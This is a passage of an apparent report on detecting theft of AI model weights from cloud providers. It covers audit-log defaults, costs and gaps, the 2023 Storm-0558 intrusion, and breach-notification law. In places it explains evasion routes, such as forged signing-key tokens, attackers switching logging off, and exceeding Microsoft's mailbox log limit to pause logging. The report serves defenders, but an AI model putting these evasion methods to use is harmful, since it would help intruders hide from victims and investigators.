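| Microsoft | Changes to resources | Logs of activity inside each resource, including storage reads | 90 days for the activity log |
| Google Cloud | Changes to resources; requests refused under a security policy | Reads and writes of stored data, except in BigQuery | 400 days for changes; 30 days for data access and refused requests |

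Google Cloud's *Logging quotas and usage limits* lists the retention periods for Google. The customer can't change the 400-day period, but in an individual project it can set the 30-day period to anything from one day to ten years.

These differences matter when a developer learns of a theft late. Suppose an intruder grants a new permission and copies a checkpoint on March 1, and the developer receives a tip on July 1. Under the default settings, an AWS or Azure customer would no longer have a record of either action. A Google customer would still have the entry for the new permission, but no record of the checkpoint being read, because Data Access logs are off by default. Even if the customer had switched them on, the entry for the read would have expired at the end of March under the default retention period.

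### The price of logging every read

AWS charges for data events from the first one. AWS currently lists a price of 10 US cents per 100,000 events delivered to S3. For a customer whose programs read 10 billion files a month, or nearly 4,000 a second, the cost is

10,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $10,000 a month.

The customer also pays to store and search the entries. If each takes up one kilobyte, a month's log is ten terabytes. AWS charges for each copy, so a company whose security team and developers each keep a complete log pays $20,000. An optional feature that looks for unusual patterns adds 3 cents per 100,000 events, or $3,000 a month at this volume, for each type of pattern.

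This cost may be a good reason for a small company to leave the logs off, but it's a weaker reason for a large AI developer. Renting 1,000 GPUs at, say, two dollars an hour each costs about $1.4 million a month, and logging 10 billion reads would add less than one percent to that.

Logging only reads of the checkpoints would cost far less, because most of the 10 billion reads would be of other files, such as training data. Reading a two-terabyte checkpoint in 64-megabyte pieces takes 31,250 requests, which cost about three cents to log. If 100 groups of inference servers each load the weights once a day, logging those reads costs about $94 a month.

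### Why reads of checkpoints often go unlogged

Developers do not normally publish their logging settings, so outsiders don't know how many developers record reads of checkpoints. But the way these logs work makes those reads easy to miss, even for a developer willing to pay for logging.

The customer has to choose which events to log, and may leave out important ones. AWS's *Logging data events* recommends filters that select only the events of interest, which keeps the bill down. If a developer limits the filter to a list of important buckets and a researcher later saves a checkpoint in a new bucket, the log won't include reads of that checkpoint. Azure customers must create a separate setting for each resource, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*. Microsoft puts reads, writes and deletions of stored files in three different log categories, each with an export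 charge. To save money, a customer could log writes and deletions, which affect its own work, and leave out reads.

Audit logs are also likely to be incomplete for development systems. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends enabling Data Access logs when possible, but says that customers who want to save money can probably exclude them in development projects. That makes sense for a company whose development projects contain only test data, but an AI developer may keep unreleased models in its development projects.

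Servers attach a shared file system and read checkpoints from it much as they would from a local disk, without sending the cloud's storage service a command for each file. These reads therefore don't produce data events, whatever logging the customer has switched on. The developer has to record them with software on its own servers.

AWS also doesn't log direct reads of a disk snapshot's blocks by default, because it classifies them as data events. It does log the request to create the snapshot, so a customer with default settings could see that someone made a snapshot of an inference server, but not whether anyone then read its blocks directly.

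### Events that no customer log contains

Some events never appear in a provider's audit logs, sometimes by design, and the customer has no setting to change this. Google, for example, does not write audit log entries for access to resources that anyone can read, which it says helps protect users' identities. If a developer makes a bucket of weights public by mistake, the permission change should appear in the Admin Activity log, but the downloads that follow won't appear in any audit log. Google's separate usage logs for storage can include such downloads, but only if the customer set them up beforehand.

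In other cases the provider meant to log an event and didn't. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025, Microsoft failed to log certain administrative actions in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, including changes to who could use an agent, how users signed in to it, and whether the agent's own activity was logged. Datadog told Microsoft on September 2, and Microsoft fixed the problem by October 5. Logging of two of the four affected event types later became unreliable again and was still unreliable when Datadog published its findings in March 2026.

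A customer could hardly have found this gap by reading its logs, because only a few kinds of entry were missing and the rest would have looked normal. Datadog found it while researching the product. A customer can run a similar test by making a harmless change and checking that a log entry appears, but the relapse suggests the customer would have to repeat the test regularly.

### Logs that the customer left off or let expire

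The best-known example of missing logs is the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Victims lacked a useful log, MailItemsAccessed, because it came only with a more expensive licence. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* notes that wider access to such logs might have exposed the intrusion earlier. Microsoft has since given more customers access.

An intruder can also create this gap by turning logging off. On AWS, a user with sufficient rights can stop or delete the customer's logs, and AWS then no longer records data events. But AWS still keeps a 90-day history of management events, which includes the command to stop logging, so the customer can find out when the gap began if it looks within 90 days.

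Providers, like their customers, can lose evidence when logs expire. In September 2023, Microsoft explained how it thought the intruder in the email case had obtained one of its signing keys, but said it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft because its retention period had passed. In March 2024, it said it had not found the file from which it suspected the intruder had taken the key.

Customers can avoid this gap cheaply. Google Cloud charges one cent per gibibyte per month for logs it keeps beyond 30 days, so keeping 1,000 gibibytes for a year adds about $110. Azure customers can keep activity log entries for up to 12 years. On either service, customers have to extend retention before the entries expire, and most have no particular reason to think about it until they need an old entry.

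### Logs that the provider lost

In September 2024, Microsoft lost logs that its customers had switched on and were relying on. A fix for a fault in its log collection service triggered another fault in the monitoring programs that send log data to its internal logging platform. Some of those programs stopped uploading properly late on September 2. Microsoft noticed on September 5, according to Help Net Security, but took about two more weeks to introduce a workaround. The workaround was to restart the programs periodically, and it was only partly effective.

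The notice to customers that Business Insider obtained dated the loss to September 2 to 19. Logs from that period were incomplete but not entirely missing, although headlines described the loss as several weeks of logs. Microsoft could not recover some of the data. It told Cybersecurity Dive that it had fixed the problem by reversing a change to the service.

The affected services included those that customers use to detect intruders. Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, had gaps in its sign-in logs. Sentinel, which searches logs for signs of attack, may have missed alerts because data never reached it. The fault also affected logs that customers send to Azure Monitor through diagnostic settings, which is how they collect records of storage reads. A developer that had set up logging correctly could therefore still have lost records of those reads.

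Microsoft said the fault was unrelated to any security compromise. Nobody has reported an attack that went unnoticed because of it, but customers would have used the missing entries to look for such an attack. Microsoft said it had informed all affected customers, although the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not heard from the company.

A smaller fault had affected Entra earlier that summer. *Microsoft Incident* (2024), a Microsoft notice that the software company Graphisoft passed on to its users, reports that between June 19 and July 29 the logs omitted the final result of some failed sign-ins with a second factor. Microsoft traced this to a configuration change and corrected it.

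When an entry arrives late or needs correction, AWS CloudTrail adds a field that gives the reason, such as a delivery delay or an outage at the service that should have reported the event. AWS calls such outages "exceptionally rare". Because the field is part of the entry, it doesn't help when an entry never arrives.

### Actions inside the provider

The audit log records requests made through the customer's account and some of the provider's routine work on the customer's behalf, such as Google's automatic addition of servers when demand rises. But an intruder working directly on the provider's hosts or storage hardware makes no request through the customer's account, so no log setting would reveal a theft by that route. Some providers offer separate logs of access by their own staff, but those cover staff using approved tools.

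Such an intrusion might leave little evidence even when it reaches the customer's own directory of users, as a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID shows. Security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, in *One Token to rule them all* in September 2025. It involved tokens that Microsoft's services use among themselves to act for a user, and could have let an outsider act as any user, including an administrator, in almost any organisation that used Entra ID.

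Obtaining such a token left no entry in the victim's logs, and neither did using it to read the victim's directory, which lists users, their roles and the organisation's settings. Changes to the directory would have produced entries, but under the name of a genuine administrator. The attack involved no login, so a victim who searched for a suspicious one would not have found it.

Mollema reported the flaw to Microsoft in July 2025, and the company fixed it within days. Microsoft also searched its internal records and told Mollema it had found no sign of abuse. Customers could not repeat that search, so to learn whether anyone had used the flaw to read their data, they had to rely on Microsoft's records being complete and on its staff having looked for the right things.

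### What an empty log proves

A developer that finds no unexplained reads of a checkpoint in its data events can be fairly confident that nobody read the checkpoint through its account without permission, provided the log was on for that bucket, is complete, and still covers the period. An intruder's reads through one of the developer's own servers might still be hard to tell apart from the server's normal activity. The result applies only to that copy of the weights.

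An empty log can mean that there was no activity to record or that logging is broken. AWS delivers no log files if the account made no requests or if the customer set the wrong permissions on the bucket that should receive them. Microsoft similarly warns customers who see no data 24 hours after turning on a log that either there was nothing to record or something is wrong with the routing. Developers can distinguish these cases by looking for reads they know took place. If the inference servers loaded the weights on Tuesday morning and the log has no entry for it, then a lack of entries for Tuesday night is not evidence that nobody read the weights then.

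How far an empty log should reduce suspicion also depends on how the thief might have got in. Let *a* be the probability, before the search, that somebody stole the weights through the customer's account, and *b* the probability of a theft through the provider's systems. Let *q* be the chance that a theft through the account would have left an entry that the developer could find. A theft through the provider's systems leaves no entry. Then

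P(theft given an empty log) = (*a*(1 − *q*) + *b*) ÷ (1 − *aq*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of theft is 10 percent for each route. If the logs were off, *q* is zero, and the total probability stays at 20 percent however carefully the developer searches. If *q* is 90 percent, a search that finds nothing lowers the total to about 12 percent. Nearly all of that is the probability of theft through the provider, which rises slightly, from 10 to 11 percent, because the search has made theft through the other route less likely. The developer would need information from the provider to reduce that probability.

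## What did the 2023 Microsoft email intrusion show about paid logs?

In May and June 2023, an espionage group read email at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the US State Department did because it paid extra for a log that few, if any, of the other victims had. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel of officials and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft and several victims.

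Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The group got into 503 related personal accounts as well as the 22 organisations. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, in the weeks around Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China.

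### A key that could open almost any mailbox

When someone signs in to cloud email, an identity provider checks the password and issues a token, a digital pass that the user's browser sends to the mail server. The identity provider signs each token with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature instead of the password, so anyone who has the signing key can make a working token for another person's account.

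Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft's staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but they stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

A consumer key should not have worked on the accounts of companies and government departments. But Microsoft published the active keys for both kinds of account in one place, and the software that its mail service used to check tokens did not distinguish between them. The 2016 key could therefore open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key could also have opened other applications that relied on Microsoft's logins. Microsoft was confident from its own logs that the group had used the key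 only for email.

Microsoft's system accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued, as long as the signature was valid. Microsoft could have caught the forged tokens by checking them against a list of the tokens it had issued. Google told the Board that it does this as far as possible. It gives each credential a unique identifier and records it in a database, so a forged credential has no matching record.

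### How the State Department noticed

The MailItemsAccessed log revealed the group's activity. It records access to messages in a mailbox, including the application used. In 2023 it was part of Microsoft's Premium audit service, which came with E5 licences for companies and G5 licences for government. The cheaper E3 licence and those below it did not include logs of individual messages being read, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers.

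The State Department's security team had three years' experience with unusual mailbox access. It had listed every application that accessed the department's mail, worked out what each one normally did, and written rules that raised an alert when something changed. On June 16, a rule called "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. An application that did not normally read the department's mail was doing so, according to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), by the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency.

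The activity might have been harmless. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the team rated this alert as only moderately serious. It investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday. By Monday it had found that the intruder had read six accounts. It later found seven more, one by examining the disk of a server the group had rented from an American hosting company. The government used a legal order to get a copy of that disk.

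Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into people's devices. It did not work out until June 26 that somebody was forging tokens. After Microsoft cancelled the signing key, the group switched almost immediately to phishing. Cancelling the key also made the investigation easier, because no genuine token could carry its signature any more and every further attempt to use it came from the group.

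CISA then imitated the attack, using tokens of its own because it didn't have the stolen key. It concluded that the group could not have taken the mail without creating MailItemsAccessed entries. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion.

The 21 other organisations therefore depended on a log the State Department had bought and a rule it had written to learn of the intrusion. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and it started looking because the department called. If the department had bought the cheaper licence, Microsoft would not have known to notify the victims until someone else detected the intrusion or the group made a mistake.

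### What victims without the licence could not check

After Microsoft told the other organisations about the intrusion, they wanted to know which messages the group had read and since when. Microsoft switched on the better logging for them, but the new logs covered only what happened from then on. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft could not supply the earlier entries because it had never collected them for customers without the licence.

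Microsoft notified the Commerce Department of the intrusion on June 23. Microsoft first reported that the group had taken data on June 21, but audit logs it supplied later showed access from June 6. Commerce could not have found this mistake by itself, and an investigation that looked only at activity from June 21 onward would have missed most of the intrusion.

Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from extra logs that its internal teams use to watch intruders. Commerce asked for those logs to make its own assessment and check its other bureaus. It received parts of its audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for, which the Board said was not enough for a complete assessment.

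So Microsoft had some records of the earlier period, though not the ones a Premium customer would have had. How much it had is unclear. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), a guide to the logs for security teams, says Microsoft used MailItemsAccessed entries to identify the victims. That is hard to reconcile with the Board's account, unless Microsoft recorded more for itself than it made available to customers.

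British investigators had similar trouble. Microsoft first reported three affected accounts to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and later found more. The British victims did not have the better logs, so the centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft's initial advice also led the centre to suspect, wrongly, that the group was stealing tokens from people's devices, especially iPhones, so it spent the first two days of its investigation collecting devices.

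The security firm Volexity worked for another victim, which had an E3 licence. Microsoft had told this client about unauthorised access, but Volexity could find nothing to confirm it. "The incident was invisible to us with the data at our disposal," its president, Steven Adair, said in SC Media's *Email hack prompts call for Microsoft to make security logs free*.

Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to May 15, but the Board heard that the group may have got in earlier, because that date depended on logs normally kept for 30 days.

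### Notices that looked like spam

Microsoft began notifying organisations around June 19 and individuals around July 4. It sent text messages, emails to people's recovery addresses and pop-ups in its authenticator app. Some victims told the FBI that they had ignored the messages as spam, which was reasonable because fraudsters also send unexpected messages about account security.

Don Bacon, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, got an email from Microsoft prompting him to change his password. It looked strange to him, so he changed the password without using the link. A month later the FBI told him that an intruder had been in his personal email. Microsoft had not explained this in its email, and a new password would not have kept out a group that could forge tokens. At some point Microsoft sent him a second message with details of the intrusion.

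Microsoft gave the FBI a list of the affected American accounts on July 10. When agents found that some owners still did not know about the intrusion, the bureau decided to contact every owner it could identify. In Britain, Microsoft sent notices to 63 prominent people between July 4 and July 14. The National Cyber Security Centre worried that some recipients would ignore the notices, and briefed the most sensitive victims itself.

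Organisations also complained about Microsoft's disclosures. The intrusion affected some government employees' personal accounts, but the law at first prevented Microsoft from giving the employees' names to their employer. Microsoft suggested that the government get a warrant, and the delay kept agencies from helping their staff sooner. Microsoft also named the Commerce Department as a victim in its first public statement, on July 11, without warning it beforehand.

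A provider's notice can therefore fail even after the provider has found the intrusion, identified the victim and sent the message. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that a phone's operating system display an alert, like the emergency alerts for missing children, because people would be less likely to mistake it for phishing. The board also wanted providers to check that victims had received their notices.

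### The theft that Microsoft could not trace

Microsoft published its explanation of the key theft on September 6, 2023. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that an automatic copy of the crashed program's memory had included the key by mistake. Staff had then moved the copy to a less protected network to look for the fault. In 2021, Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's account that had access to the copy.

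Each of these steps was possible, but Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had not found any memory copy containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the public statement until March 12, 2024, more than six months after publishing it and only after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers were using the statement to judge their own risk. Customers who believed that Microsoft had found the flaw would also have believed that Microsoft had fixed it. If nobody knows how the group got the key, the same method may still work, and the Board noted that the group might have taken other keys.

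Microsoft's investigators had worked through 46 hypotheses about how the theft happened, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Nine months after the discovery, they still did not know, and they had no logs of the theft to search. CISA's playbook dates the theft to late 2021, but the Board, which questioned Microsoft about it at length, concluded that the company did not know when it happened.

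To address this gap, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended (Recommendation 5) that providers log all access to their signing keys and keep the logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires. For a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and cancelled in 2023, that would have meant keeping the oldest entries for about nine years. The Board suggested ten years or more for some especially valuable logs.

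Storm-0558 had to use the stolen key on Microsoft's own servers, where a customer eventually noticed the intrusion. If a thief runs stolen model weights on other machines, the developer has no such chance to notice their use.

### Should security logs cost extra?

The argument over paid logs started before the intrusion. In November 2022, Nextgov's *CISA Director* (2022) reported that Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, did not think big technology companies should charge extra for event logging. The agency wanted software providers to include it by default.

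The intrusion gave CISA a strong example, but its first warning, published with the FBI on July 12, strongly encouraged other organisations to turn on Premium logging, which required a paid E5 or G5 licence. Senator Ron Wyden compared the extra charge to selling a car and then charging more for seatbelts and airbags. About a week later, CISA's Goldstein was blunter, writing in *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins* that charging more for necessary logs was "a recipe for inadequate visibility".

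The Board also opposed selling detailed security logs as a paid extra, writing in its report that "this course of business should stop." It wanted providers to agree on a minimum standard, under which customers would get a log of all access to their business data, including access by the provider, at no extra charge. The provider would keep the logs for at least six months by default.

In July 2023, Microsoft agreed to widen access to logs. Its announcement, *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, said that logs "do not prevent attacks" but can help investigators afterwards. It also said that customers have "varying preferences and needs" for where they save their logs, how they analyse them and how long they keep them, and that they have to consider storage capacity. Shortly before the announcement, a spokesperson had said that the company was "open to other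 models".

The first of these points is true, but it understates how useful the log was at the State Department. Although the log did not stop the group from getting in, it led to the cancellation of the key, which ended the group's access everywhere.

The point about storage is stronger. CISA's playbook warns that the expanded logs can be up to ten times as large as before. When agencies asked who would pay for the extra storage, they were told that neither CISA nor the White House budget office would.

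Microsoft limits the number of MailItemsAccessed log entries by leaving out detail. When the desktop version of Outlook copies a whole folder, the log names the folder but not the messages in it. When someone opens messages one at a time, the log combines those opened within two minutes into a single entry. If a mailbox produces more than 1,000 entries in less than 24 hours, Microsoft stops logging this activity for the next 24 hours, so an intruder who reads enough mail could create a gap in the log. Microsoft says that fewer than one percent of mailboxes reach the limit, so CISA advises investigators to treat such a pause as a possible sign of an intruder.

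Another objection is that most of the 22 organisations would probably still have missed the intrusion if Microsoft had given them all the MailItemsAccessed log in 2022. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. Buying the log would not have been enough for State without the rules its staff had written.

This objection weakens the claim that free logs would have led to many more detections, but it matters less once a victim knows about the intrusion. Commerce, the British investigators and Volexity all knew that something had happened and were looking for evidence, so a log would have been just as useful to them even if nobody had read it before. A small company that can't analyse its logs every day can still hire a firm like Volexity after a breach.

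Customers may also buy too little logging if each decides for itself. The State Department's purchase benefited 21 other organisations that had not paid for it. A company that weighs the price of a log only against its own expected losses will ignore the benefit to others, and may reasonably choose the cheaper licence.

### What customers get now

In July 2023 Microsoft promised to give customers of its Standard audit service, at no extra cost, more than 30 types of log that had been reserved for Premium. It also promised to extend the default retention period from 90 days to 180. The changes were to start in September.

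The longer retention took effect on October 17, but Standard customers had to wait longer for MailItemsAccessed, the log used to detect Storm-0558. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security specialist who expected them to wait until September 2024. The first 11 logs became generally available in November 2023 and covered Microsoft's video service and its social network for employees. According to Microsoft, the other 19, for email, Teams and SharePoint, came later.

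US agencies were among the first to get the expanded logs. In February 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that the logs would be available to every federal civilian agency that used Microsoft's audit service, whatever its licence. Microsoft completed the worldwide rollout in June 2024, a year after the State Department's alert. That August, a senior CISA official told Cybersecurity Dive that organisations were already using the new logs to detect threats, but gave no examples or numbers.

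CISA published its playbook for all organisations in January 2025, after an earlier version for federal agencies. It explains how to confirm that log entries are arriving and how to use them to look for an intruder. It also describes settings that a customer could easily miss. The logs of what people searched for in their email and in SharePoint can show what an intruder was looking for, but they are off by default. If a customer turns on the email search log for one type of sign-in, Microsoft stops managing the log settings for that type, so the customer may not automatically get logs that Microsoft adds later. Some of the cheaper business licences did not have auditing on by default.

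Microsoft's Premium service still offers more than Standard. According to Microsoft's 2026 documentation, the differences are mostly in how long customers can keep logs and how quickly they can collect them.

| | Standard | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Default retention for email, files and the user directory | 180 days | One year |
| Default retention for other records | 180 days | 180 days |
| Retention for ten years | No | Yes, with a further licence for each user |
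| Customer can set its own retention rules | No | Yes |
| Speed of automatic log collection | Basic | About twice as fast |
| Extra details in some entries, such as a message's sensitivity label | No | Yes |

A 180-day log would have covered the entire known intrusion into the State Department's email. But US federal rules require agencies to keep Microsoft's audit logs for longer than that, easily searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18. An agency with the Standard service can meet the rule by copying its logs elsewhere. The ten-year option applies only to entries created after the customer sets it up.

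### What became of the Board

The Board made 25 recommendations, but it was advisory and could not enforce them. Microsoft had promised the free email logs before the Board began its review. The large providers still have not fulfilled the broader proposal, which was to log all access to customers' data by default and at no charge. An AI developer that relies on their default logs is in much the same position as an E3 customer in 2023, though it can switch on the missing log without a new licence.

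The Board lost its members in January 2025, before it could pursue the matter further, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. The department cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. At the time, the Board was investigating how another Chinese group had hacked nine American telecommunications companies. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, argued that the government should keep and improve the Board, comparing it to the agency that investigates transport accidents.

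The Board's seats were still empty in November 2026, Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, after a run of failures at Microsoft and elsewhere. Officials had not tied any of the failures to hackers. Microsoft wrote its own account of its outage, much as it had first done with the stolen key, and there was no Board to question it. The same month, members of both parties in Congress proposed a new review board for cyber and AI incidents, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

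## When must a provider tell customers about a breach?

Most breach laws require a company to report to a government. Only a few require a cloud provider to tell its customers, and those usually apply when an intruder reaches personal data or disrupts a service. A thief who copies model weights may do neither, so an AI lab may have to rely on its contract with the provider to be told of the theft.

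### The GDPR and personal data

The best-known duty to tell customers about a breach is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a lab stores its users' conversations on rented machines, the lab is normally the controller and the cloud provider is its processor.

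Article 33(2), in *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires a processor to notify the controller of a personal data breach "without undue delay after becoming aware" of it, but sets no limit in hours. The 72-hour limit in Article 33(1) applies to the controller's report to the regulator. A controller can skip that report if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A processor has no such exception, so it must report every personal data breach to the controller, which then judges the risk.

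The GDPR also gives little detail on what the processor's notice should contain. According to *Data breach notifications*, a page from Croatia's data protection regulator, AZOP, the controller's report must describe the nature of the breach and, where possible, how many people it affects. Processors have no equivalent list, although their contracts must require them to help the controller meet its duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving controllers 96 hours to report breaches to regulators and requiring those reports only for high-risk breaches. The proposal did not cover the processor's notice.

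Regulators disagree about whether weights are personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a large language model doesn't store personal data. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that the answer depends on the model. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of getting people's data out of it is insignificant.

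A lab whose weights were stolen could therefore argue that the theft was a personal data breach and that the provider should have reported it. Few labs would want this argument to succeed, because the GDPR, including people's right to have their data erased, would then apply to the model itself.

The lab is more likely to learn of a breach if the intruder also reached personal data. Users' requests often contain personal details, so a breach of an inference server would probably require a notice, which would alert the lab that its weights were at risk. A storage system that holds only checkpoints might contain no other data that the GDPR covers.

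### When a provider becomes aware

Nearly all these deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the breach, which can be long after its first warning. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets detailed cybersecurity rules for cloud providers. Under these rules, a provider that detects a suspicious event, or hears of one from someone else, such as a customer or journalist, must assess it in a timely manner. The provider counts as aware once that assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred.

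The GDPR test is similar. Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, says a company is aware of a breach once it is sufficiently certain that the breach affects personal data. It adds that the 72-hour deadline is an outer limit, so a company that can report earlier must do so.

Let *D* be the time from the intrusion to the provider's first alert, *A* the time it takes to assess the alert, and *N* the time from awareness to the notice. The customer learns of the breach after

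*D* + *A* + *N*.

A 24-hour or 72-hour deadline limits only *N*. If an intruder goes unnoticed for 60 days and the provider then spends 12 days confirming what happened, a notice sent within 24 hours of awareness arrives on day 73 and still meets the deadline.

It makes sense not to start the clock at the first alert, because large providers receive far more alerts than there are real intrusions, and customers notified of every alert would soon stop reading the notices. The duty to assess promptly also limits *A* somewhat. But the evidence of when a suspicion became a reasonable certainty is in the provider's internal records, so a customer can't easily tell whether the provider was slow.

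Poor logs can prevent the notification period from starting. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security *leading to* the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it, and standard cloud contracts use similar wording. A provider may know that an intruder controlled a host but have no record of what the intruder read there. A cautious provider would assume that the intruder read customers' data, but a less cautious one could say that it is not aware of any such access.

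### EU rules for cloud providers

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers cloud providers and data centre operators whatever kind of data they hold. Each member state applies it through its own law. Under Article 23, a provider must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

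Under the implementing regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected malicious action compromises the confidentiality of stored data related to the service. This rule sets no minimum number of affected customers, so the theft of one lab's checkpoint appears to meet it. If the cause is not malicious, the compromise must affect more than 5 percent of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever number is smaller. Data centre operators must also report when someone compromises physical access to the building.

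The regulation also treats the theft of trade secrets as significant, but only if the secrets are the provider's own. This trigger would not apply to a lab's weights, even though they may be among the most valuable secrets the provider stores.

All these reports go to the authorities. A separate sentence in Article 23 requires providers, where appropriate, to notify customers of "significant incidents that are likely to adversely affect the provision of those services". Copying a checkpoint doesn't interrupt the service, so a provider could report the theft to a national authority within a day and conclude that NIS2 doesn't oblige it to tell the lab. The lab could reasonably answer that keeping data confidential is part of the service, but the text doesn't settle the point.

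The same article requires providers to tell customers what they can do about a significant cyber threat that may affect them. This could help a lab if the intruder took keys that the lab can replace. It is less useful if the intruder copied the weights, since the lab can't recall the copy.

Two other EU laws do little to fill the gap. One is the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duty took effect on September 11, 2026, but falls on manufacturers of digital products, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026). The maker of a hypervisor might have to warn the cloud provider that uses it, without anyone having to warn the lab.

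The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must report a major technology incident to its regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. To make this possible, DORA requires the firm's contracts with technology suppliers to oblige them to help with incidents. Suppliers that support the firm's critical or important functions must also accept reporting obligations, but DORA leaves the deadline for these reports to the contract.

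DORA gives an AI lab no rights as a cloud customer, because the lab isn't a financial firm. But if the lab sells its model to a bank, it becomes one of the bank's suppliers and may have to report breaches to the bank. These could include an intrusion that the lab's own cloud provider hasn't told it about.

### The UK bill

Britain is considering a notification duty better suited to stolen weights. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would require cloud providers, data centre operators and companies that manage other firms' IT systems to notify affected customers. *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm TLT, explains that the bill covers cloud companies as "relevant digital service providers".

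Under the bill as introduced in November 2025, a cloud provider would have to send the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator, an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a full one within 72 hours. Its duty to customers would begin only after the full notification. It would then have to take reasonable steps to identify the UK customers the incident was likely to harm, and notify them as soon as reasonably practicable. Each notice would have to describe the incident and explain why the provider thought it was likely to harm that customer.

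When deciding whom to notify, the provider would have to consider whether the incident was likely to compromise the confidentiality of "any data relating to the customer". That phrase isn't limited to personal data, and it seems to cover a checkpoint. Compromise only has to be "likely", so a provider that had lost control of a host would not need a log showing that the intruder had opened the file.

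A provider might still not have to tell a lab about a breach. The duty covers only customers in the United Kingdom, so a Californian lab that rents machines in London might not qualify. The incident must also have, or be likely to have, a significant impact in the UK. Cloud providers would judge this by several factors, including the number of users affected, the confidentiality of users' data and any effect on the economy. A theft from one lab would affect few users, but it might have a large effect on confidentiality and the economy.

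The authorities might not be able to pass on news of a breach. The bill would let them share details of an incident with other regulated companies to prevent similar incidents, but not confidential information or anything that might harm a regulated company's commercial interests. An AI lab might not be a regulated company.

In September 2026 the government changed the bill to widen the range of data that providers must consider when deciding whether to report an incident, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that providers would also have to keep affected customers informed as an incident develops.

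Ministers have also begun to use the bill to address AI. The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament on October 12 that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed an amendment a week later to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen, with details to follow in secondary legislation.

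None of this is law yet. The bill passed its third reading in the House of Commons on June 16, 2026, according to UK Parliament's list of its stages. The Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords are due to take up the bill again on December 7. The law firm Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* points out that existing UK rules don't require a provider to report an intruder who has compromised its systems but hasn't yet disrupted them.

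### US federal rules

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, sets the shortest deadline for notifying customers. Its incident procedures require a provider to tell the agencies that use its service within one hour of identifying an incident. Federal law's definition of an incident includes anything that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality of information. An agency that kept model weights in an approved service could therefore expect notice within an hour of the provider identifying a breach, though a notice sent that early may contain little detail. The provider owes this duty only to agencies, so a private lab using the same provider could not expect such notice.

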